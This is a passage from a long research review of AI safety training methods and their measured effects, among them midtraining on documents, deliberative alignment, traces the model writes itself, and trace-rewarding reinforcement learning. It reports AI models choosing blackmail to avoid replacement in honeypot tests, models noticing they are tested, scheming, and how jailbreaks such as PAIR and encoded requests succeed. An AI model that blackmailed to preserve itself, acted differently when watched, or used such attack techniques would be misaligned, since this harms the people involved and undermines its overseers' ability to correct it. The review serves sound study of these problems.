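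Models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content. The researchers guess that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, and mainly learns how to use those facts from chats. If the assistant in a chat states facts that are new to the model, the model may instead learn that the assistant makes things up.

Fourteen million tokens of stories reduced misconduct in the honeypots, although they weren't specifically about blackmail or anything like it. A much larger set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result can't be compared with the earlier fall from 22% to 3%, because it covers only blackmail and starts from a model with very little chat training. Adding about 12,000 stories in which the AI copes well with ordinary difficulties, for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm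 in a hard conversation, reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

Models trained this way might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The researchers think the models do more than recite it, because those that knew more facts about the constitution also tended to blackmail less. That evidence is fairly weak, since the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could separately increase knowledge and reduce blackmail. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still had this gap.

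### Whether the gains last

Reinforcement learning comes after these stages and could undo their effects. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were trained on constitution documents and then each on a different dataset: the same generic data, chats about harmlessness, or chats about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Anthropic reports that the versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in showing admirable behaviour.

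In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the harmlessness tasks and made the system prompts more varied. The tasks never required the tools, but the model's honeypot scores improved somewhat faster. Apparently, some of the original gap in training arose because the safety examples had not included tools.

Both experiments used reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour. Developers also do a great deal of reinforcement learning on maths and programming, where the reward depends only on solving the problem. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested that case in March 2026, with much less success.

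OpenAI's researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, the second on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. The documents explained why the AI rejected the alternative. All three versions then learned to reason through training on maths, code and similar questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions differed in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar behaviour, although the version trained on good documents did better on blackmail. On tests of agents, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

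OpenAI used fictional scenarios from an earlier study as its documents, did not try to teach the model its own specification, and did not follow the documents with examples of good conduct in chats. Anthropic's documents described its model's specification, and Anthropic combined them with such examples. Either difference might explain why the results conflict.

### Model Spec Midtraining

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested documents and examples together. They first trained a model on documents that discuss its specification, then fine-tuned it on conversations that follow the specification. The idea is that examples alone don't establish which principle they illustrate.

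In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the fine-tuning data was identical, the difference came from the reasons in the documents.

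For a more serious test, they wrote a specification about how an AI should regard its own replacement. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of simple conversations, each a single question and answer, while the tests put the model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced. The table shows how often two Qwen models took harmful actions in these tests.

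| Model | Before this training | Fine-tuning on answers with traces | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column is modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. Training on documents and then fine-tuning on answers without traces also did better than this method on both models. So a developer who wants a model to learn a principle can put the reasons in documents and leave them out of the trace. Li and colleagues point out that this may help with oversight, since training directly on traces could make them less useful for monitoring.

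They also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Training on documents first reduced the fine-tuning data Qwen3-32B needed to reach the same result by a factor of about 60 when the data had no traces, and about 10 when it did. This suggests that documents and traces partly teach the same thing. With enough data, Qwen3-32B did as well when trained on traces alone as when trained on documents first. Both methods brought misconduct close to zero, so the test was too easy to separate them.

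In a LessWrong discussion of *Model spec midtraining*, one of the researchers said that the Qwen models in these tests had already learned to follow instructions before they were trained on the documents. The team wanted to know whether the method could help finished models. By default, training on the documents comes earlier, before the model has learned that it is an assistant.

A further experiment compared three specifications based on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third expanded them into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but they differed more in how often models misused a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Because the two longer specifications were the same length, this is better evidence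 for the value of reasons than Anthropic's comparison of transcripts, though the fine-tuning data here included traces.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applies a similar method to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers found that the chat stage effectively instilled the traits they wanted, even in situations unlike the training data.

### Models that recognise the test

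Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but there is reason for caution. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison from Haiku 4.5's system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a model's testing, the company declines to give full results for these scenarios. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative.

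Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on honeypots. During Sonnet 4.5's training, internal features that respond to fake or suspicious content became more active when the model read honeypot scenarios. When researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test, it sometimes behaved worse, but still no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, so its improvement was at least partly real.

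For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped using the honeypots and instead used data in which users ask for help with ethically difficult problems. An early version of the model mentioned being in a test less often, but by the end of training it mentioned this about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects this came partly from teaching the model to think about why a user might be asking for something, since one possible reason is that the user is testing it. Suppressing the signs of suspicion had no effect on the sabotage and framing tests and slightly increased blackmail. Anthropic no longer treats these tests as its main evidence about such behaviour.

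The broader automated assessment is therefore important to the case for advice data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it too covers a limited set of failures. They experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models, and they can't fully explain why their methods work. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

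### Whether the trained models reason before they act

These experiments show that a model can learn reasons without training on a hidden trace, but they don't establish that the model can then do without written reasoning.

When a training answer gives reasons and then an action, its loss has the same form as the loss for training on a trace, with the reasons in place of the trace. Turning extended thinking off moves the reasons into the visible answer, but the model can still use them to work out what to do.

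However, it matters whether the reasons come before or after the decision. In the power-grid conversation, Claude says near the start that it shouldn't choose the number, and most of its analysis comes afterwards. Reasons written after a decision can't have helped the model reach it within that reply. A model trained on examples like this may learn to make the decision directly and explain it later.

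In the published excerpts from the tests, models reason in writing before they act, whether or not they choose blackmail. After training on advice, the model facing Kyle writes several hundred words and lists five options. It rejects blackmail as coercion, rejects spreading gossip about the affair, and considers raising concerns about the rushed schedule. It then notes that the company's leaders have approved the wipe, and accepts it. One model that chose blackmail acknowledged that its plan might count as blackmail, then decided that its goal was too important to give up. Training changed the content of the reasoning, but the excerpts can't show how either model would have acted without reasoning first.

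Kutasov and colleagues' statement that thinking was off refers to their training data, not to the tests. Anthropic did compare the two settings on a released model, Sonnet 4.5. It ran about 52,000 prompts, half with thinking on and half with it off, and found two deceptive actions with thinking off and none with it on. Both rates are very low, but Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like these. Turning thinking off also removes only the separate trace. An agent can still write an analysis in its ordinary output before it uses a tool, and Sonnet 4.5's published responses to similar honeypots begin with such an analysis.

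The other experiments have the same limitation. OpenAI prompted its models to reason before every answer or action, and Li and colleagues found the twisted safety rules by reading what their models wrote while deciding. To test whether a model has absorbed the judgement itself, researchers would have to make it choose its action in the first few tokens, without analysing first, in situations unlike those it trained on.

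## Training the model on the safety reasoning itself

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for its first reasoning models. The method trains a model on traces as well as answers. Guan and colleagues saw two weaknesses in earlier safety training. Models had to answer at once, however complicated the request, and they had to infer the developer's rules from labelled examples without seeing the rules. A model trained with deliberative alignment recalls the relevant rules in its trace, applies them to the request, and then answers. Other researchers have since built open versions of the method, with widely varying results. Much of the variation seems to come from what the traces contain and which model wrote them.

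### How OpenAI produced the examples

Guan and colleagues noticed that o1 models could often work out the right response when the prompt included OpenAI's safety specification. Including it in every user's prompt would be slow, since the rules run to many pages and most requests are harmless, and the model might still overlook the relevant rule. They therefore used the specification only to produce training data.

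The model that wrote the data could already reason but had no safety training. Each prompt had a topic label, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour, and came with the detailed rules for that topic and summaries of the rules for the others. The model focused more on the right topic this way than when it received the whole specification. Its instructions were to analyse its proposed answer, cite only the rules that applied, and decide whether to comply, refuse or give a safe completion.

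A second reasoning model, the judge, scored each trace and answer against the same rules. It scored every example several times, and the researchers used the lowest score because any one run might miss a problem. If each run independently missed a flaw 20% of the time, three runs would all miss it only 0.8% of the time. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so the actual benefit is probably smaller. Taking the lowest score also throws out good examples that happened to get one harsh score. For some prompts, a person or another model had already labelled the ideal type of response, not always correctly. The researchers presented this label to the judge as another AI's opinion, and the judge had to explain whether it agreed.

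The researchers kept the high-scoring examples and used them for context distillation. They removed the specification from the prompts, then fine-tuned the original model on the traces and answers, together with data for other abilities. Because the traces cite rules that no longer appear in the prompts, the model can learn to predict the traces well only by learning the rules.

In one of the published examples, a user encodes a request by shifting each letter 13 places and asks for a reply that doesn't print the decoded text. The encoded question is how to take untraceable payments for a porn site to avoid being found by the police. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, notes that running the site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggests otherwise, finds the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. In another example, a user wants a sentence about bestiality translated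 into Spanish. The model goes back and forth over whether the ban on such content covers translation, finds an exception for text that the user has supplied, and translates it.

During the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge again scores responses to safety prompts against the rules, but is given only the answer. Guan and colleagues hid the trace from the judge because rewarding a model for how its trace reads could encourage deceptive traces. OpenAI used the fine-tuning stage for all its o-series models and added the judge's reward for o1 and o3-mini.

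### What the training changed

On StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), o1 scored 0.88 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers directly, scored 0.37. The score measures safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each request. o1 also refused fewer of the questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless (7%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o). But o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training. A trace was also not the only way to resist the StrongREJECT attacks, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not write one, scored 0.90 when human reviewers did the grading, close to o1's 0.92.

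The researchers' ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, are more informative. They used a version of o1-mini with reduced training and included safety data in fine-tuning, in reinforcement learning, in both or in neither. Including it in both worked best on disallowed content, response style and jailbreaks, while using it in only one gave intermediate results. Safety training also increased over-refusal in this setup.

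They also put the specification in the prompt of a model with no safety training. It followed the rules less well than the fully trained model, and in many cases less well than the one with safety data only in fine-tuning. It was especially poor at following the style rules, such as the one limiting a refusal to a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the detailed rules for every topic would not fit in the prompt, so this model received only summaries.

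Memorizing safety rules may also weaken a model's general reasoning. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains a model to look up the safety rules when it needs them. For comparison, the researchers replaced phrases in the traces about retrieving the policies with phrases like "According to my safety guidelines". The model trained on the rewritten traces had the worst general reasoning scores in all four settings they tested. Letting a model look up the detailed rules for one topic would avoid the problem of length, but OpenAI did not test this.

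Guan and colleagues checked whether the trained model cites the right rules. They extracted sentences from its traces that contained words such as "policy" or "allowed", and had another model match them to a topic in the specification. When the right response was a refusal, the trained model cited the right topic 75% of the time, compared with 27% for a model without safety training. For safe completions, the figures were 91% and 21%. The matching was lenient, since a remark that illegal content is not allowed counted as citing the policy on illicit behaviour. Citing a rule also doesn't prove that the rule determined the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models often stay biased towards their first decision even when parts of the trace look like deliberation.

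To test the model on requests unlike those in its safety data, the researchers trained one version without any safety examples in other languages or in codes such as base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. They then gave it both kinds of request. For encoded requests, a model passed only if it refused every encoded version of the same request.

| Safety data in training | Passed on encoded requests | Refused jailbreaks in other languages |
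|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 44% |
| English only, nothing encoded | 97% | 69% |
| All | 95% | 68% |

Leaving out these examples made no measurable difference. The trace plausibly explains the result for encoded requests, because once the model has written out the decoded text, the request is in ordinary English, like those it trained on. The training transferred only partly to other languages, and even the fully trained model failed to refuse about a third of the jailbreaks in those languages.

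The ablations don't include a model trained on the same answers with the traces removed. Every model in them wrote traces, including the ones without safety training. The experiments therefore show the value of safety training in a reasoning model, but not how much of it comes from the traces and how much from the carefully filtered answers. Some of the open versions of the method come closer to testing this.

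### SafeChain and STAR-1: traces from a larger model

Most of this open work uses small reasoning models, such as R1-7B and R1-8B, that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the traces of its large model, R1. These small models reason well for their size but comply with many harmful requests. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter version with the Llama model DeepSeek built it from, and found that training on long traces had made it less safe.

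To fix this, they took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, half of them written in the style of jailbreaks. R1-70B wrote five responses to each. The researchers kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged all five responses safe, and then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples with traces. The process used no specification, so the traces show only how R1-70B reasoned when it gave a safe answer.

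The improvement was modest. R1-7B's share of safe responses rose from 36% to 53% on StrongREJECT and from 50% to 61% on WildJailbreak, with little change in most maths and coding scores. The filter may be partly responsible, because it favours prompts that the model already handles well and removes those where it has most to learn. If a model answers a prompt safely half the time, all five responses will be safe only 3% of the time, compared with 59% if it answers safely 90% of the time.

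*STAR-1* (2025) follows OpenAI's method more closely. The researchers wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, stating the policy's objective and how to respond. They sorted 41,000 harmful instructions into these categories, then gave a model each instruction with the relevant policy and had it write a reasoning trace and an answer. A judge model selected the best 1,000 examples for training.

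In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared several such datasets. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, SafeChain lowered R1-8B's attack success rate from 52% to 45%, while STAR-1 lowered it to 21% with a fortieth of the data. This suggests careful selection and explicit rules matter more than quantity. But STAR-1 also raised R1-8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 0.4% to 12%.

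Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe, raising its attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 4% to 39%. R1-70B, which wrote the traces, gave unsafe answers to 45% of StrongREJECT requests in Jiang and colleagues' tests. The filter had removed the unsafe answers from the data, but apparently not everything that made R1-70B's way of reasoning unsafe.

### Why copied traces can fail

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) looked for what such filters miss. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected DeepSeek-R1's responses, and kept those that a classifier labeled safe based on both the trace and the answer. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 of these responses and 100 responses to harmless questions.

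On R1-7B, the attack success rate for plain harmful questions fell from 60% to 20%. But under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording a request in light of the target's replies, it fell only from 66% to 54%. On Qwen3-14B it barely moved, from 92% to 90%. The researchers found five risky patterns in the training traces:

- The model never recognises that the request is harmful.
- It recognises the harm but wavers over whether to provide the harmful content anyway.
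- It firmly rejects the harmful content but considers going along with the harmless-looking parts of the request, such as playing a character.
- It mentions dangerous details while explaining why it won't help.
- It decides to refuse and then complies.

Filtering made most of these patterns much rarer, but the share of traces with the third, which the researchers call weak vacillation, doubled from 33% to 66%. They tested its effect on R1-7B with sets of 250 examples. After ordinary filtering, the attack success rate was 45%. Removing all the other risky patterns did not lower that rate, but also removing weak vacillation lowered it to 21%.

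In a trace of this kind, the model might refuse to explain how to make a bomb but plan to write the refusal in the voice of the mad scientist the user asked for. Nothing in the trace is dangerous, so a safety classifier accepts it. But a model trained on hundreds of such examples learns to start by cooperating with the jailbreak, and in a new situation it may not stop before it produces something harmful.

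Only 6.6% of the responses had none of the five patterns, so filtering out the rest would discard most of the data. Zhang and colleagues instead changed their prompt to DeepSeek-R1, telling it to assess the risks first, keep harmful information out of the trace, and refuse at once if the request broke the rules, without looking for other ways to fulfil it. Across the four models, the average attack success rate under PAIR was 13% after training on the new data, compared with 63% after training on the original traces. Over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 6.7% on R1-7B and from 2.7% to 10.7% on Qwen3-14B.

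This remedy suits clearly harmful requests in disguise, such as the attacks in this study, but it suits borderline requests less well. A good answer to the earlier question about painkillers depends on looking for a safe way to help. In OpenAI's translation example, the trace went back and forth before reaching the exception that allowed the model to help, and a judge looking for Zhang and colleagues' patterns might well have rejected it. OpenAI could tolerate some wavering because its traces drew on a detailed specification that could settle the matter.

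Long traces were also unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write short traces, averaging 155 tokens compared with 397 for traces from the improved prompt, and attack success rates were about the same overall. A fixed checklist of eight harm categories worked just as well, though it raised over-refusal to 14.7% on Qwen3-14B. The longer traces mostly added speculation about the user's motives, such as whether the user was just curious, which rarely changed the decision.

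### ThinkSafe: traces the model writes itself

OpenAI avoided one possible problem by having the same model write the traces and learn from them. Lee and colleagues' ThinkSafe does this with small open models. They assume that a model that complies with a harmful request can often detect that the request is harmful, but its tendency to follow instructions is stronger.

The researchers put an extra instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes a trace and a refusal, and Llama Guard checks them. The model responds to harmless prompts without the extra instruction. The researchers then remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on its own accepted responses.

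A short piece of mathematics shows the appeal of this. Let p₀ be the model before safety training and α the probability that its response to a given prompt passes the safety filter. Let p₀⁺ be the distribution of its accepted responses, so that p₀⁺ = p₀/α for each response that passes. Then for any distribution r of accepted training responses, whoever wrote them,

KL( r ‖ p₀ ) = −ln α + KL( r ‖ p₀⁺ ).

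The left side measures how far the training data is from what the model would naturally write. The term −ln α is the smallest this distance can be when only safe responses are accepted, about 1.4 if a quarter of the model's responses pass. The last term is zero when the data consists of the model's own accepted responses, and positive when it comes from another model whose accepted responses have a different distribution.

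It would therefore be ideal to use responses the model generates without the extra instruction, but on some harmful prompts almost none would pass. The instruction produces many more refusals but also changes which refusals are common. Lee and colleagues show that if this distortion is small enough, ThinkSafe still stays closer to the original model than borrowed data does. They also point out that closeness alone doesn't determine how well the trained model performs.

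ThinkSafe seems to have helped in the paper's experiments. On Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 38% to 10%, and average accuracy on maths and science questions rose from 74% to 77%. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 35% to 9%, and the model refused 1.2% of harmless questions. With STAR-1, the same model had an attack success rate of 24% and refused 6.8% of harmless questions. R1-8B was an exception, with a HarmBench attack success rate of 21% after STAR-1 and 27% after ThinkSafe. But STAR-1 also made R1-8B refuse more harmless questions and lowered its maths and science accuracy by three points, while ThinkSafe left accuracy almost unchanged. A model can write good refusals for itself only if it already knows what to refuse, and DeepSeek's small models may know less about this than Qwen3 does.

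To test whether the teacher's size was the problem, Lee and colleagues swapped data between two small models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each lost reasoning ability when trained on the other's traces, and Qwen3-1.7B's average score fell by 22.6 percentage points.

These comparisons depend a good deal on the details of training and testing. Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on STAR-1 and measured an over-refusal rate of 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues measured 34% for the version released by STAR-1's developers, using a different selection of XSTest questions. Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which changes a model less than full fine-tuning does and may account for part of the gap.

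### The same training without traces

Three of these projects also trained models on safety examples without traces, which OpenAI had not done. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes before training and after each kind of training. The rows use different tests, so only figures within a row are comparable. For ThinkSafe, each figure is an average of three attack success rates and an over-refusal rate. The last four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o's short traces with a fixed one-sentence refusal.

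| Data and model | Before | Trained with traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, R1-7B | 64% | 47% | 5% |
| SafeChain, R1-8B | 53% | 38% | 2% |
| ThinkSafe, R1-7B | 44% | 29% | 44% |
| ThinkSafe, R1-8B | 39% | 19% | 34% |
| ThinkSafe, Qwen3-0.6B | 48% | 30% | 27% |
| Short traces, R1-7B | 63% | 7% | 63% |
| Short traces, R1-8B | 60% | 6% | 35% |
| Short traces, Qwen3-14B | 60% | 13% | 1% |
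| Short traces, R1-32B | 52% | 1% | 27% |

The ThinkSafe rows are the cleanest test because ThinkSafe deleted the traces from the refusals and kept everything else. On R1-7B, this removed all the benefit of the training. In the SafeChain rows, however, training without traces worked far better than training with them.

The treatment of harmless requests probably explains much of this conflict. In the ThinkSafe and short-trace experiments, examples of harmless requests kept their traces, so the model learned to skip the trace only when it recognised a request as harmful. Zhang and colleagues observed that the trained model left the thinking section empty and refused when it recognised the harm. When a jailbreak fooled it, the model wrote a trace as usual, with no safety examples to guide what it wrote, and could go on to comply.

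In the SafeChain comparison, GPT-3.5 answered both the harmful and the harmless prompts without reasoning traces. After training on 40,000 such examples, the model may have stopped writing traces almost entirely. That could account for some of the safety gain, since Jiang and colleagues found separately that these models are much safer with thinking off. It could also explain why R1-7B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, fell from 39% to 15%, although the model improved on easier coding tests. Jiang and colleagues attribute the safety gain to GPT-3.5's strict moderation, which probably contributed. They didn't report how often the trained model refused harmless requests, so some of the gain may be over-refusal.

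Qwen3-14B does not fit this pattern. Training on fixed refusals made it safer than training on traces did, and it still refused only 4% of harmless questions, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 64% to 26%. For most of these models, safety examples without traces are risky if the model will reason at deployment, because they leave its reasoning about dangerous requests untrained or damage its reasoning elsewhere. This is a reason to match the training data to how the model will run, but it doesn't show that a model must write a trace to be safe.

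### RAPO: rewarding the trace as well as the answer

ThinkSafe and STAR-1 use only fine-tuning. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did, but lets the judge score the trace.

Their starting point was that models write too little about safety when an attack is elaborate. They sorted the sentences in Qwen3-1.7B's traces by whether they concerned safety. On the simplest level of one set of jailbreaks, safety sentences made up 55% of the trace when the model refused and 27% when it complied. On the hardest level, those shares fell to 25% and 6%, and the attack success rate rose from 9% to 58%. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that the number of safety-related steps needed for a refusal grows in proportion to the number of harmless ideas wrapped around the harmful one.

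The measurements don't establish that writing more about safety causes refusals, because a model will naturally write about safety if it is already going to refuse and about the task if it is going to comply. They are also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that short traces are enough, because those traces are almost entirely about safety.

RAPO begins with fine-tuning on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, which teaches the model to open every trace with a separate paragraph of safety analysis. The model writes these training paragraphs itself, with instructions to give more detail for more complex requests. In reinforcement learning, a judge gives the opening paragraph 1 point if its analysis is adequate for the request's complexity, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety. The final answer earns 1 point if it refuses a harmful request or properly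 addresses a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The two scores are added, so refusing a harmful request after a shallow analysis earns more (1) than complying after an adequate one (0).

RAPO reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 62% to 7% on Qwen3-8B and from 69% to 6% on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When trained on STAR-1 instead, the same two models had rates of 21% and 49%. RAPO also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 0.8% to 9.6% on Qwen3-8B. It had less of an advantage over other methods against attacks that adapt to the model. Under PAIR, one such attack, the success rate on Qwen3-1.7B was 17% with RAPO, slightly worse than the 14% with a rival method that fine-tunes the model to infer the user's intent.

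The researchers also tested the parts of RAPO separately on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | Attack success rate on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 36.1% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the trace | 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer | 22.3% |
| Full method | 15.8% |

Rewarding the trace alone achieved little beyond the initial fine-tuning. A model can learn to write a good safety analysis and still comply with the harmful request. Rewarding the answer produced most of the improvement, and rewarding both worked best. OpenAI's choice to hide the trace from the judge may therefore have reduced robustness somewhat, at least judging by these small models. OpenAI hoped that hiding the trace would reduce the incentive to falsify it, which RAPO's tests do not measure. RAPO's judge was also just the original model with special instructions.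 In the last round of training on Qwen3-1.7B, it still rated 76% of the analyses as inadequate.

### Behaviour that survives from the original model

A model can learn to reason about safety and still sometimes behave as it did before. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied this in 42 pairings of seven teacher models and six student models. The students had up to 14 billion parameters and were not originally reasoning models. They learned from traces that the teachers, who were given safety policies, wrote for the STAR-1 prompts.

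Larger teachers gave safer responses but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers damaged the students' general abilities. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on general tests fell by about half.

The training made models harder to attack. Under PAIR, the attack success rate against a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 68% to 18%. But the students' behaviour was inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, and in many cases where a single response had been unsafe, most of the eight were safe.

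They then fed each finished response to the student's original and trained versions, and measured how similar the two networks' internal states were at the last token. Unsafe responses produced more similar states than safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe ones came from parts of the model's behaviour that training had hardly changed.

As a test, they had the trained model write eight responses and chose the one with the lowest similarity. This reduced attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful requests. These reductions are relative, so a 31% reduction would lower a 40% success rate to about 28%. Picking a response at random had almost no effect, and picking the one in which the model was most confident made the results worse. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, choosing by similarity still reduced attack success by 22% to 48%, so reinforcement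 learning had not removed the inconsistency.

The evidence that the original model is the cause is suggestive but indirect. Training taught these students to write a safety analysis that the original would never have written, so any response with a thorough analysis will look unlike the original's, and the measure may partly detect whether that analysis is present. The students were also small, and the researchers trained only a limited set of added parameters, which may let more of the original behaviour survive than OpenAI's full training does. The selection method also requires eight responses for every request, and it lowered scores on general tests by about 8% to 11%.

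### What OpenAI has reported since

In 2025, OpenAI worked with the evaluation company Apollo Research to extend deliberative alignment from harmful requests to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers do not share. An unofficial summary, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), reports that the method substantially reduced covert actions. It also reports that the two organisations warned that the field is not prepared for models that recognise when they are being tested and whose reasoning people can't read.

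OpenAI has described its newest safety training in vaguer terms. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, it credits "new robustness safety training techniques" with making the model significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including during longer tasks. These techniques could be a development of deliberative alignment or something quite different. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

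## What reasoning at deployment adds to safety decisions

The models in the previous section learned to reason about safety, and they do so again each time they answer a user. Researchers can measure what this reasoning at deployment adds by running one model on the same requests with thinking on and with thinking off. They need to look at attack success and over-refusal together, because thinking may make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which should lower both rates, or it may make the model generally more cautious or more obliging, which lowers one rate and raises the other.

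### More time to reason on hard requests

The best evidence for reasoning at deployment comes from OpenAI's o1. Guan and colleagues varied how much computation o1 could use for its trace and ran it on several safety tests. With more reasoning, it resisted more of the StrongREJECT jailbreaks and followed OpenAI's style rules more closely when it gave medical or legal advice. Its results stayed roughly flat on the other tests, which covered over-refusal, the style of plain refusals, and the style of replies to people at risk of self-harm.

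Their explanation is that only the first two tests were hard for the model. StrongREJECT combines several tricks in one prompt, and the rules for medical and legal advice are much more complex than those for a plain refusal. The rules for self-harm replies are also complex, but o1 had trained on more examples of self-harm replies than of medical and legal advice. If that training is why extra reasoning made no difference to self-harm replies, then practice in training can partly replace reasoning at deployment, at least for situations the developer has foreseen.

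With more reasoning, o1 resisted jailbreaks better without refusing more harmless requests, so the extra reasoning seems to have improved its judgement and not just made it more cautious. But this evidence comes from a single 2024 model that OpenAI had trained to consult its rules in the trace, and the test compared more reasoning with less without including a condition with no reasoning.

### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning starts

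*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), the most thorough study of the question, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Narutatsu Ri and two colleagues at Princeton tested four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. They ran four safety classifiers on each final answer and, when they needed a yes-or-no label, counted the answer as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

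They first checked whether they could predict a refusal before the model had done any visible reasoning. As a model reads text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The state at the first token of the trace already reflects the whole request, but the model has not yet worked anything out in writing. For each prompt, the researchers recorded this state and whether the model went on to refuse. They then fitted a probe, a very simple formula that tries to predict the second from the first:

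P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the hidden state, compressed to 100 numbers, and w is a list of 100 weights. The term w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. The researchers chose the weights using four-fifths of the prompts, tested the formula on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every prompt. The formula is too simple to evaluate a request by itself, so if it predicts well, the hidden state must already contain the likely outcome in an easily readable form.

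The probes predicted refusals well, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher refusal probability to a randomly chosen request that the model refused than to one that it answered. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When the researchers set a threshold to turn the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, 76% to 88% were right, weighting refusals and compliances equally. A similar probe that saw only the first word of the trace did little better than chance. The signal was weak while the model read most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

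A decision that can be predicted early may still depend on the reasoning, just as a teacher may be able to predict which pupils will solve a problem that they still have to work out. Ri and colleagues also point out that some requests are so clear that they need no deliberation. The probes were wrong about 12% to 24% of the time, and the reasoning may matter most in those cases. To learn what the reasoning does, the researchers had to change it and see whether the outcome changed.

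### Cutting the trace short

For each prompt, they had the model write eight traces. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and also kept the whole trace, then sampled eight final answers from each of these starting points. If the decision is still open at the 20% mark, the eight answers should include both refusals and compliances. Writing q for the share that are refusals, they measured disagreement as

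4q(1 − q).

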